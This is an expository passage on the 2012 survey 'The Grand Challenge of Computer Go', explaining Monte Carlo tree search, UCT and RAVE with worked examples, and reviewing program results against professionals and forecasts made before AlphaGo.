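# "The Grand Challenge of Computer Go" (2012): what the survey said and how AlphaGo overtook it

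## The 2012 article and the state of computer Go it described

Researchers began writing programs to play the board game Go in the 1960s, and for decades those programs lagged far behind chess programs. In March 2012 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a survey of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method that had started to narrow the gap. MCTS grows a tree of moves step by step and judges positions by the results of many simulated games. The survey's seven authors were Sylvain Gelly, Levente Kocsis, Marc Schoenauer, Michèle Sebag, David Silver, Csaba Szepesvári and Olivier Teytaud. They described programs that matched strong amateurs on the full-sized board but still fell short of professionals, and they did not predict when a program would catch up. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the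 company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players without a handicap.

### The authors and their earlier work

The article fills eight pages (volume 55, issue 3, pages 106–113) in the magazine's section for research highlights, and most of what it explains was already several years old. In a footnote the authors traced the material to three works of 2006 and 2007. Kocsis and Szepesvári wrote the first, a conference paper on UCT, the version of MCTS that adds a bonus to rarely tried moves so that the search does not abandon good moves after early bad luck. Gelly and Teytaud, with Yizao Wang and Rémi Munos, wrote the second, a technical report on the Go program MoGo. The third was *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT* (2007), in which Gelly and Silver introduced rapid action value estimation, or RAVE. RAVE judges a move from all the simulations in which a player made it at some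 later point, and not only from those in which it came next. (The footnote misprints "Knowledge" in the title as "Learning".)

In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning and Simulation-Based Search in Computer Go*, Silver (2009) named Gelly and Wang as the original developers of MoGo, with research contributions from Munos and Teytaud. He gave Gelly most of the credit for turning RAVE into a practical technique, and named Teytaud as the leader of later work on MoGo, including the effort to run it on many processors. Schoenauer and Sebag belonged to the same research group near Paris as Gelly and Teytaud. The survey is therefore an account by participants, written from the side of MoGo and UCT. Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was the first to play Go with MCTS, is cited in the survey but is not one of its authors.

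The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the 2007 paper a Test of Time Award ten years later. Ukhanova (2017), in *Seminal Ideas from 2007*, noted that Silver had by then become the lead researcher on AlphaGo.

The computer scientist Michael Littman introduced the article on the preceding page in a short piece, *A new way to search game trees* (Littman, 2012). He wrote that variations of MCTS may let programs beat human players at Go, where the search techniques used for chess and checkers are less viable. He also wrote that random sampling quickly separates strong moves from weak ones, and that game-playing algorithms have uses in other fields.

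The article's evidence is somewhat older than its 2012 publication date. The latest game it includes took place in 2010, and its chart of program ranks stops at January 2011. The article is best read as a description of computer Go at about the start of 2011.

### The game and its ranks

Black and White take turns placing one stone on an empty intersection of a square grid, and Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A player may not fill the last liberty of their own group unless the move captures something. The ko rule also bars a player from immediately retaking a stone if that would recreate the previous position, because some exchanges could otherwise go on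 forever.

Under these rules, a group that encloses two separate holes, called eyes, is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. Players call such a group alive, and they call a group that cannot escape capture dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go lies in telling which groups are alive and which are dead before they have been played out.

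The game ends when both players pass. The player with more territory, meaning empty points that only one side controls, wins after an adjustment for captured stones. Chinese rules count living stones instead of captures, but the two systems nearly always produce the same winner. White also receives a bonus for moving second, called the komi, and a half point in the komi prevents ties. *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013) gives an example on a 7×7 board in which Black has 21 points and White has 28 plus a komi of 5.5, so White wins by 12.5.

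The standard board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 intersections. Players also use 13×13 and 9×9 boards for teaching and quick games, and programmers use them because they are easier. A win on 9×9 is weak evidence of strength on 19×19.

When two players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places extra stones, called handicap stones, before play begins. Nine is the most in regular use. The survey defines an even game as one with no handicap stones and a komi of 7.5. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, and each rank of difference corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. A 3 kyu player would therefore take four stones against a 2 dan player, who is four ranks higher (2 kyu, 1 kyu, 1 dan, 2 dan). Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, which begins above the amateur one, so a 4 dan professional is much stronger than a 4 dan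 amateur. The survey defines a "top professional" as a professional who has recently won at least one major tournament.

Go has an unusually wide range of skill levels. Couëtoux and colleagues measured this range as the number of players one can line up so that each beats everyone lower in the line at least 60% of the time. They put the number at around 40 for Go, much higher than for any other known game. A program could therefore rise many levels and still be far from the top.

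### Why the chess method failed

Chess programs overtook human champions by looking ahead. They list their possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, their own replies to those, and so on, which produces a branching structure called a game tree. Minimax search then works backward from the ends of the branches, taking the highest value among the continuations when Black is to move and the lowest when White is. Gelly and colleagues drew a toy tree of three moves with two choices at each. If Black opens one way, White can choose between continuations worth +7 and −2 to Black. If Black opens the other way, White can choose between +9 and −4. White will pick −2 in the first case and −4 in the second, so the best Black can guarantee is −2.

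No program can search this way to the end of a real game of chess or Go. A practical program stops after a certain number of moves and scores the position with an evaluation function instead of playing the game out. It also uses alpha–beta pruning to skip branches that cannot affect the result. This method works only when the tree is narrow enough to search to a useful depth and the evaluation function is good enough to trust at that depth, as in chess, checkers and Othello.

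Go is much larger than chess by every count in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*:

| | Go | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Possible moves per turn | about 200 | 37 |
| Turns in a typical game | about 300 | 57 |
| Possible positions | more than 10¹⁷⁰ | 10⁴⁷ |
| Legal sequences of moves | about 10³⁶⁰ | 10¹²³ |

The rows are not quite consistent. Two hundred choices on each of 300 turns would make about 10⁶⁹⁰ sequences, while 10³⁶⁰ is closer to what 250 choices over 150 turns would give. The discrepancy does not affect the argument. Using the figures in the first row, a search four moves ahead without pruning covers about 1.9 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go, and the ratio grows with every further move.

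Size is the better-known part of the explanation, but probably the less important one. Chess has more legal positions than 9×9 Go, which has only about 10³⁸ according to *MoGo*, a set of slides by Gelly, Wang and colleagues on the program of that name. If the number of positions were the only difficulty, the methods that worked for chess should have worked on the small board. But the first program to reach amateur dan level even there was MoGo, which used MCTS, as Gelly and Silver (2011) reported in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*. The comparison is imperfect, since an empty 9×9 board still offers 81 moves against chess's 37. However, Couëtoux and colleagues also concluded, from the history of the field, that the main obstacle to the traditional methods was the lack of an evaluation function that was both fast and reasonable.

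Positions are harder to score in Go than in chess, where adding up the pieces gives a fair first estimate because a player who has lost a queen for nothing is probably losing. Go stones are all alike, and each player adds one per turn, so the totals stay nearly level unless somebody makes a large capture. Counting territory is also unreliable, because the borders are still open for much of the game and the player with less territory often has a better strategic position to make up for it. Gelly and Silver judged simple measures such as material count to be "next to worthless in Go".

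"The Grand Challenge of Computer Go" also estimated that the effects of a move can take 50 or 100 moves to appear, and they can turn up on the far side of the board. Couëtoux and colleagues reproduced a game from April 2003 in which the Korean professional Lee Sedol, later AlphaGo's opponent, started a ladder against Hong Jansik. A ladder is a running chase in which the attacker threatens capture at every step. Even a weak player could have worked out that this one would fail, but Lee, playing Black, started it on purpose. In the opposite corner, White had already won a race to capture eight of Lee's stones. The ladder's forced moves ran across the board toward that corner and reversed the result, so Lee killed the white stones there and won the game. An evaluation function that scored the two corners separately would have marked the opposite corner as lost for Black and the ladder as a blunder.

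Programmers had tried to hand-code the judgement that programs lacked. Traditional programs matched positions against databases of many thousands of patterns, some of which had taken expert players years to enter. According to Gelly and Silver, after thirty years of such work, programs still evaluated positions no better than weak amateurs. IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* called it extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a program to master Go by the traditional combination of search and evaluation. MCTS offered a way around the problem because it plays simulated games to the end, where the rules alone determine who has won.

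### What the authors expected

Gelly and colleagues wrote in the abstract that Go programs "now play at human-master levels and are beginning to challenge top professional players". In the introduction, they wrote that the field "awaits a triumph analogous to the 1997 chess match", in which IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov. They gave no date or probability for such a triumph, and did not say whether more computing power would be enough or whether the field needed another new idea.

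The closing paragraph of "The Grand Challenge of Computer Go" comes closest to explaining what made Go hard. It lists among the game's difficulties an evaluation function that is "difficult to construct by hand or learn from experience". This was a fair description of the record up to 2011, since researchers had tried both for years with modest results. AlphaGo later outdated this statement more than any other in the article, because DeepMind's program learned such a function.

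"The Grand Challenge of Computer Go" expressed more confidence in MCTS itself, calling it a new paradigm for planning that might have implications well beyond two-player games. There was already some evidence for this. MCTS had become the leading method in other board games, such as Hex and Amazons, and in a competition for programs that must play games they have not seen before. Researchers had also applied it to scheduling, natural language processing and biometrics. These wider uses were part of the reason for studying Go from the start, since many practical decisions also involve an enormous number of options and delayed consequences.

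The article's phrase "human-master levels" can mislead readers who know chess about how strong the programs were, because a chess master is well above ordinary club strength. The article's chart of Go ranks labels 30 to 1 kyu "Beginner" and 1 to 7 dan amateur "Master", with the professional ranks above them. A "master" in this sense is any amateur of dan rank, and a "beginner" may have played for years. Gelly and Silver had already used "master" this way in the title of *Achieving Master Level Play in 9 x 9 Computer Go* (2008). "The Grand Challenge of Computer Go" describes the programs' strength more plainly in its body, which puts them at professional dan level on the 9×9 board and at strong amateur dan level on 19×19.

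The other phrase is "several victories against top professional players", which appears early in the introduction without the board sizes or handicaps. The results section uses the term "top professional" for only one opponent, Zhou Junxun, a 9 dan professional. Zhou lost an even game on the 9×9 board and a game on the full board in which he gave the program seven stones. The caption to the 9×9 game describes it as the first victory over a 9 dan professional "in an even game" but doesn't state the board size, though the diagram shows it. None of these statements is false, and the results section gives the conditions, but the abstract and introduction make the programs sound closer to the professionals than they were. A year later, a paper by Couëtoux and colleagues, including Teytaud, more bluntly described Go programs as "still by far weaker than the best human players".

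## How Monte Carlo tree search chose moves

### From random games to a growing tree

The simplest way to choose a move from simulated games, without a search tree, is to try each legal move in turn, play many games from it using a fixed rule to choose both sides' moves, and count Black's wins. If Black wins W(a) of the N(a) games that start with move a, the estimated value of a is W(a)/N(a).

The fixed rule has to be partly random. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* gives the example of a rule that finds the best move in 90% of positions and errs in the other 10%. Without randomness, the rule would play the same game from a given position every time, with the same errors, and repeating it would add no information. Random choices vary the errors, so averaging can cancel some of them. They also show how easy a position is to win, which matters against an opponent who makes mistakes.

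*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* credits Bruce Abramson with the idea, in 1990, of adding chance to games that have none. Bernd Brügmann applied it to Go in 1993 with a program called Gobble. *Monte Carlo Permutation Search* (Cazenave, 2025) describes Gobble as the first program to gather statistics from random games of Go. Bruno Bouzy and Bernard Helmstetter reported further work on the method in 2003.

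Random games alone can overrate a bad move. Suppose a Black move wins against 49 of White's 50 replies and loses to the other one. A White player moving at random finds the refutation one time in 50, so the move scores about 98%, although a competent opponent would play the refutation at once. More simulations don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how the move does against random play.

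The solution is to adjust White's choices as results come in, which requires keeping a record for each position near the start of the simulated games. Bouzy did this by growing a tree level by level and discarding the worse-looking moves after each round. In 2006 Coulom objected, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, that a move can look bad until the search finds a strong follow-up, and by then Bouzy's method may have cut it permanently. Coulom's program Crazy Stone, which played on the 9×9 board, grew its tree one simulation at a time and never let a move's chance of selection fall to zero. For 19×19, Coulom wrote that a single tree covering the whole board "does not seem reasonable", but the programs that reached strong amateur level a few years later used MCTS on the full board.

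MCTS deliberately leaves some moves out of its search, which looked strange to researchers trained on minimax. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that they had learned to try every move, because one that looks harmless may lead to a deep attack.

### The four phases

Each simulation has four phases, and the program repeats them until its thinking time runs out. In the descent, it starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing the highest-scoring move on Black's turns and the lowest-scoring on White's, until it reaches a position with no recorded continuation. In the roll-out, it plays both sides from there to the end of the game using a fixed, partly random rule. In the update, it adds one visit to every position on the path of the descent, and one win if Black won. In the growth phase, it adds to the tree the first position that the roll-out reached and records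 the game's result there.

Each simulation therefore adds one position to the tree, mostly below moves that have done well, so the tree grows deeper in some places than in others. The simulated play improves as the tree grows. In the example of the single refutation, White's winning reply soon has a better record than the other 49, so the descent chooses it more often and the estimated value of Black's move falls towards its true value.

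The update gives each position the average result of its simulations, whereas minimax would give it the value of its best continuation. Coulom tested both methods on 9×9 positions by comparing each estimate with a better one from twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the average was off by about 6 points of score and the maximum by about 42, because the move with the highest value at that stage usually got it from lucky simulations. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was slightly more accurate, with an error of 1.5 points against 1.9. Crazy Stone used a mixture of the two that shifted from the average to the maximum as simulations accumulated. UCT uses the average, which approaches the best move's value as that move collects most of the visits.

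### The UCT score

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took UCT's bonus for rarely tried moves from a problem about slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and must divide the coins between the one that has paid best so far and those that have had too few tries to judge. A good strategy is to be optimistic, and to rate each machine near the top of the range that its results make plausible. UCT treats the moves at every position in the tree as a row of such machines and gives each move the score

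Z(s,a) = W(s,a)/N(s,a) + C·√(log N(s) / N(s,a))

Here s is the position and a is the move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that chose a from s, W(s,a) is the number of those that Black won, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s. The logarithm is natural, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The term with C, the exploration bonus, shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others. On White's turns, the program subtracts the bonus and chooses the move with the lowest score.

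*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* illustrates the method with a small tree after 12 simulations, of which Black won nine. One was a roll-out from the starting position itself, and the other 11 went through three Black moves, a1, a2 and a3. With N(s) = 11, their records give these scores:

| Move | Wins/visits | C = 0 | C = 1 | C = √2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0/1 | 0.00 | 1.55 | 2.19 |
| a2 | 6/7 | 0.86 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
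| a3 | 2/3 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 1.93 |

With no bonus, the search continues with a2, which has the best record. With C = √2, the value in the slot-machine formula that Kocsis and Szepesvári started from, it returns to a1, which lost its only game. With C = 1, it picks a3 by a small margin.

With C = 1, the next simulation goes through a3. The tree holds two White replies to a3, each simulated once, and Black lost the first simulation and won the second. If White has no other legal replies, their scores are −0.83 and 0.17, and the search follows the reply with the lower score. That reply has no recorded continuation, so the roll-out starts there. If Black wins the roll-out, the record of a3 becomes 3/4 and the scores for a1, a2 and a3 become 1.58, 1.45 and 1.54. If Black loses, the record of a3 becomes 2/4 and its score falls to 1.29. Either way, a1 has the highest score, so the following simulation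 tries it again.

A move with no visits has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. Programs usually treat the score as infinite, so that every move is tried once before any is tried twice. On an empty 19×19 board, this takes 361 simulations for the first position, and the same problem recurs at each new position deeper in the tree.

### What the consistency proof promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT is consistent, meaning that if C is large enough, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root of the tree falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. Many other versions of MCTS had no such guarantee, and a search that always picks the move with the best record so far can stay with an inferior move forever.

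The proof gives little indication of how well UCT can choose a move in the few seconds or minutes a program has. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on artificial games that lasted D turns, with B moves available at each turn. Each move had a random value, and the sign of the sum of the values played decided the winner. UCT needed on the order of B^(D/2) simulations to settle on the correct move, about the same as the number of positions alpha–beta had to examine. For B = 2 and D = 20, that is roughly a thousand. For Go, with about 200 moves and 300 turns, the same formula gives 200¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁴⁵. This extrapolates very far from tiny trees, but no plausible correction would reduce the number to one a computer could run. A more practical finding from the same tests is that UCT needed fewer simulations if a small rate of wrong choices was acceptable.

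Convergence can also be slow because a move's value changes as play further down the tree improves, while its average still includes results from earlier, worse play. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* credits Coquelin and Munos with pointing this out and proposing a correction. It concludes that UCT should do best where a shallow search gives values close to those of a deeper one.

A more basic doubt about the slot-machine comparison is that a gambler loses money on bad pulls, while a Go program loses nothing by simulating a bad move, as long as it plays a good one in the end. Coulom made this point in 2006, but added that inside the tree the best move should still get the most simulations, because it determines the value of the position above it. Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, went further and argued that UCT is "unlikely to be the best fit" for choosing one action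 at a time. The case for UCT in Go was always mainly that it worked in practice, and it was also simple and easy to extend.

### RAVE

Basic MCTS estimates the value of each move separately in each position, which is wasteful in Go because a good point in the lower left corner is often still good after an exchange in the upper right. Brügmann had used this in Gobble with a heuristic called all-moves-as-first (AMAF), which credits a move with the result of every simulation in which the player made it at any time. RAVE applies the idea within the tree. A move's RAVE record at position s draws only on simulations that passed through s, and it counts Black's and White's moves at the same point separately.

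In the example tree, a1 has a record of 0/1 as an immediate move. But Black played a1 at some stage in nine of the simulations and won seven of them, so its RAVE record is 7/9. MoGo combined the two figures in a weighted average:

score = (1 − β)·W/N + β·W̃/Ñ

W and N are the ordinary wins and visits, and W̃ and Ñ are their RAVE counterparts. The weight β starts near 1 and falls towards 0 as N grows. With β = 0.9, the score of a1 is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.70, so the search may choose a1 again even though its only game was a loss.

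That β is illustrative but realistic. Rautureau, Cazenave and Piette (2026), in *Generalized Rapid Action Value Estimation in Memory-Constrained Environments*, used the weight Ñ/(Ñ + N + 0.01·Ñ·N) on the 9×9 board. With one visit (N) and nine RAVE simulations (Ñ), the weight is 0.89. If both counts grow in proportion, it drops to 0.47 at 100 visits and 0.09 at 1,000, when the move's estimated value depends almost entirely on its own record.

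RAVE misleads the search when the order of moves matters, as it does in close fighting. A move that saves a group now is worthless after the opponent has captured the group, and a move that looks pointless can become vital once a neighbouring stone is in place. RAVE combines the results from all these cases. If this gives the best move a low estimate, the search may not return to it for many simulations. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* acknowledges that RAVE is not guaranteed to help, but reports that in Go it helped much more often than it hurt.

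The MoGo team also found that with RAVE the program did best when C was zero, which meant no exploration bonus. The example suggests why. Without RAVE or a bonus, a1 would stay at 0/1 as long as either of the other moves had a win. With RAVE, its value keeps changing while the search explores other moves, because a1 also appears later in those simulations. The slot-machine problem assumes that pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others, but with RAVE, simulating one move also gives information about other moves. An exploratory simulation therefore adds little new information and takes time that could be spent on a more promising line.

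This reasoning fails after very many visits to a position, because β goes to zero and only direct trials can then correct a wrong record. But the tree widens so fast that most positions get only a few visits. MoGo thus played best without the condition on which the consistency proof depends.

### Expert knowledge as virtual games

A new position in the tree has no simulation results, but the program may already contain some information about which moves are good there. MoGo added this information to the record as imaginary simulations. Real results gradually outweigh them, so a bad estimate slows the search but does no permanent harm. For example, if a rough estimate puts a move at 60% and the programmer trusts it as much as 50 simulations, the move starts with 30 wins from 50 visits. If it then wins only 20 of its first 50 real simulations, its record becomes 50/100. After 950 real simulations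 at the same 40% rate, the record is 410/1,000, and the original estimate has almost no effect.

At first the estimates came from self-play. Gelly and Silver built them from a million yes-or-no features of the board and set the weights by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the next one in the game. The best later results came from combining handcrafted rules with patterns from expert games. For each arrangement of stones around a point, the team counted how often it occurred in a database and how often the expert then played at that point. If a pattern appeared 2,000 times and the expert played there 300 times, the ratio would be 0.15. Larger patterns are more specific but rarer, so the program used the largest one with enough matches.

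The resulting number is the chance that an expert would choose the move, not the chance of winning after it. If experts split evenly between two excellent moves, each gets at most 0.5. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* still allows using the number as a starting win rate, and mentions adding it directly to a move's score as an alternative.

### Better roll-outs and stronger roll-outs

Knowledge can also go into the rule that plays the roll-outs. Gelly and Silver, in *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, tried their learned values there as well as for starting records. Completely random roll-outs are weak, and a sensible rule can improve the search a great deal, but the strongest rule is not the best one. A stronger rule is usually slower, which leaves time for fewer simulations. It also tends to be more predictable, so it repeats its remaining mistakes across games and averaging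 can't remove them.

MoGo's programmers wrote their roll-out rule by hand, and it chose at random among a few moves that matched expert patterns. Other researchers set the weights of the patterns automatically, so that the roll-outs picked each pattern about as often as human experts did. A third method, simulation balancing, adjusted the rule to bring the average result of the roll-outs close to the true value of the position, rather than to make each move strong. In practice, it used an estimate from a deep search in place of the true value.

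An example shows how simulation balancing differs from supervised learning. Suppose a deep search gives Black a 60% chance of winning from some position. Rule X chooses moves with some randomness, and Black wins 60% of its roll-outs. Rule Y always plays the same way, and Black always wins. Supervised learning minimises the average squared gap between each roll-out's result (1 or 0) and the target of 0.6. That gap is 0.24 for X and 0.16 for Y, so supervised learning selects Y, even though its estimate is always wrong. Simulation balancing instead minimises the squared gap between the average result and the target. That gap is 0 for X and 0.16 for Y, so it selects X. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* cites tests in which balanced roll-outs outperformed those from supervised learning.

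### Many processors

More simulations make MCTS stronger, and it is easier to spread over many processors than alpha–beta search, which is notoriously hard to divide. The MoGo team ran their program on 800 cores of Huygens, a Dutch supercomputer. Processors that share memory can all work on one tree, while separate machines each grow their own and typically average the records of positions near the root.

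Running the search on 800 cores gives less than 800 times the benefit. A single processor finishes each simulation before starting the next, so each result can redirect the search. Processors running in parallel start simulations before the others' results are available, so they may all follow a line of play that the first result would have ruled out. If a program ran every simulation at once, it would build no tree and would only play random games.

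### Where RAVE is still used

Neural networks later replaced these statistics in the strongest Go programs, but they need training in advance. Cazenave considers that impractical in general game playing, where a program meets a game it has not seen before, and in models of biological systems that change with every run. Programs in these fields usually use GRAVE, a 2015 variant of RAVE. When a position has few visits, GRAVE uses the RAVE records of a position higher up the tree that has more. Cazenave cites a data set of 268,386 plays between 61 programs in 1,494 games, in which whether a program used GRAVE was the best single predictor of its strength.

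Cazenave's method extends GRAVE with another record, which covers every simulation that contained the moves leading to the current position, in any order. With equal thinking time, it won 58 to 64% of its games against GRAVE on Go boards from 9×9 to 15×15. Like MoGo, it has no exploration bonus.

The main drawback is memory use. On a 9×9 board, every position needs up to 82 extra records, one for each point and one for passing. These took 656 bytes per position in Rautureau and colleagues' program. They wanted GRAVE to run on phones and microcontrollers, and cut the number of stored positions from 10,000 to 160 without a measurable loss of strength. Their program runs a small second search at each new position and keeps the results but not the search tree. It also reuses the memory of positions it has not visited recently.

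RAVE records can also help explain a program's choices. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype for Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. In a position from Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, the program chose a move with an estimated 55% chance of winning, although 95 others had higher estimates, one of them 100%. Its printed explanation was that those moves had slightly worse AMAF scores. A perfect estimate at that stage probably rests on a few lucky simulations, and RAVE discounted such luck in MoGo.

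## Match results, server ranks and the forecasts drawn from them

### The survey's evidence

*The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* judged programs by their ranks on KGS, an online Go server, and by individual games against professionals. KGS computes a player's rank from even games against ranked humans. Before MCTS, the strongest programs, such as The Many Faces of Go, ranked at 6 kyu. By about January 2011, where the survey's rank chart ends, an MCTS program called Zen had reached 4 dan, a rise of nine ranks in about four and a half years. The survey put Zen in the top 5% of about 30,000 ranked players.

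On the 9×9 board, MoGo beat Guo Juan, a 5 dan professional, in 2007 in a game with 10 minutes per side. In 2008 it beat Catalin Taranu, also 5 dan, in a game with a longer time limit. Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the 9 dan Zhou Junxun in 2009.

On the full board, programs beat professionals only with handicap stones. The survey gives the year of each win, and the months below come from computer-go.info, where Nick Wedd kept a list of games between humans and programs.

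| Date | Program | Professional | Stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Zhou Junxun, 9 dan | 7 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Li-Chen Chien, 1 dan | 6 |
| November 2010 | Zen | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 6 |

GameSpot's *Pro go player beaten by AI* reported that MoGo, running on a machine with 800 processors, beat Kim by only 1.5 points.

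### The games the programs lost

The survey lists only the programs' wins, while Wedd's list shows how often they also lost. Guo Juan won two of the three games against MoGo in 2007, though Wedd marks them "no komi?", so they may not have been even games. Taranu also won two of three against MoGo, whose main computer worked only in the game MoGo won. Zhou and Fuego each won one game in August 2009, and six months earlier Zhou had won all four games against MoGo on the small board.

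The full-board record is similar. Zhou played four seven-stone games that week and lost only one. By a count from Wedd's list, programs won four of their 19 seven-stone games against professionals between September 2008 and the end of 2010. Six weeks after the win over Kim, MoGo lost to him twice with seven stones, and in one of those games it spent moves 39 to 73 playing out a ladder that could not work. After another seven-stone game that month, Zhou said he had known by move 30 that he would win.

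A fair handicap is one at which each side wins about half the games, so seven stones was still too few. The first win at a given handicap tends to come well before that handicap is fair. A program with a one-in-five chance in each game has about a two-in-three chance of winning at least once in five games (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). A record of first wins therefore makes programs look stronger than they were, and the effect grows with the number of games played.

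The opponents and conditions also varied. The two six-stone wins in the table came against a 1 dan and a 4 dan professional, while the nine-stone win came against an 8 dan. MoGo ran on supercomputers, but Crazy Stone beat Aoba on an eight-core PC. The professionals had little practice against programs. Wedd noticed that at the February 2009 event in Taiwan, every human who both won and lost against MoGo lost the first game and won the rest.

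Players could learn to beat the older programs much more easily. In 1995 HandTalk beat two of three young champions with a 13-stone handicap. Three years later Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had studied its weaknesses, gave it at least 17 stones and won. Wedd thought this problem had become less serious with MCTS, because its randomness makes it hard for an opponent to set up a particular blunder.

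Strength could also depend on the colour a program played. Müller (2010) reported in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010* that Fuego played well with White on 9×9, beating a 4 dan professional and reaching a winning position against Zhou before losing. It lost one-sidedly with Black and in its handicap games on 13×13.

KGS ranks are better evidence than any of these games, because they come from many opponents and count losses. They could still overstate Zen's strength. Zen rarely met the same opponent more than twice, so few people could learn its habits. Many of the games were also fast, and hurried humans make mistakes that programs don't. The ranks support the survey's description of Zen as a strong amateur, but they don't measure its distance from professionals.

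### Zen and the Tromp bet

In 1997, long before MCTS, the British software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist and 2 dan amateur, thought the answers too optimistic and offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Cook accepted. According to computer-go.info, he could use any program on any hardware that he could bring to the playing site.

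Tromp and Cook settled the bet at the London Open tournament at the end of December 2010, with the match shortened to seven games of 90 minutes a side. In a forum poll before the match, 22 of 36 voters picked Tromp and seven picked the computer (shapenaji, 2010, *The Shodan Go Bet*). Tromp won the first four games against The Many Faces of Go. But Cook could not use Zen, which was probably the stronger program, because its author had declined to enter it.

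Zen played Tromp in a rerun in January 2012. The American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012) gave the format as best of five on KGS. Zen, running on a single computer with two six-core processors, won 3–1. Tromp had won the bet with about a year to spare. The score alone is weak evidence that Zen was stronger, since a given player would win a best-of-five match against an equal opponent 3–0 or 3–1 about 31% of the time. But it agrees with Zen's KGS rank, which was higher than Tromp's European rank.

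*Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), a blog post on the match, gave Zen's rank on the KGS server as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. A reader objected that Zen owed its rank to fast games and would play at about European 3 dan in a tournament. The blogger answered that a slower version, with 20 minutes a side plus overtime, was also ranked 5 dan, but later accepted the reader's estimate after learning that a KGS player is weaker than a European player of the same rank. Zen later reached 6 dan on KGS, according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*.

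### Four stones, and then a long wait

The survey was out of date the month it appeared. On 17 March 2012 Zen played two games against Takemiya Masaki, a 9 dan professional, and won by 11 points with a five-stone handicap and by 20 points with four stones. Zen won by more with the smaller handicap, which shows how much single games vary. According to the British Go Association, Takemiya said, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far".

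The usual handicap for the best programs then stayed at four stones for about four years. Crazy Stone beat two 9 dan professionals with four stones, Ishida Yoshio in March 2013 and Yoda Norimoto in March 2014, and on both occasions Zen lost to the same opponent at the same handicap. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, also a 9 dan professional, gave Crazy Stone three stones and won, then gave DolBaram four and lost. In November 2015 DolBaram played Lian Xiao, a 7 dan professional, in a match where the handicap changed after each result. It lost with four and five stones and won with six. In February 2016 Zen beat another professional with four stones.

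On 23 March 2016, Zen finally beat a 9 dan professional, Kobayashi Koichi, with a three-stone handicap. Another program, DarkForest, lost to Kobayashi that day with the same handicap. AlphaGo had finished its match against Lee Sedol, without a handicap, the week before.

Longer matches against strong amateurs suggest a similar level. Franz-Josef Dickhut, a German 6 dan, beat Crazy Stone 3–1 in even games in 2014 and Zen 3–1 in 2015. Kierulf wrote in *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (November 2015) that the leading programs were "approaching top amateur strength". He thought their main remaining weakness was handling several complicated fights at once, because the search might solve each fight alone but not all together.

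Programs were also weaker on the 9×9 board than some accounts implied, including IEEE Spectrum's 2014 description of the best ones as "on a par with the best human players". Zen lost all six of its 9×9 games against three professionals in November 2012, and all four against two others in February 2014. That November O Meien, a 9 dan, scored 4½ out of 6 against six programs running on laptops. The survey's "professional dan level" is easier to defend, since programs did win a fair share of 9×9 games against professionals. In a 2011 event MoGo won nine of 30 against ten professionals ranked from 1 to 5 dan.

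### Forecasts from computing power

After Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997, predictions about Go differed by most of a century. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go, a remark quoted in Smithsonian's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. That August, Finney (1997) reported in *Computers and games* that players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, gave about a 60% chance of a computer Go champion before 2020. Their forecast was much more accurate than Hut's, although Finney took the odds to mean that a computer champion was unlikely soon.

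In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, predicted that a world-champion-level Go machine could exist within ten years. He gave a detailed plan for how it could work by brute force, as Deep Blue had.

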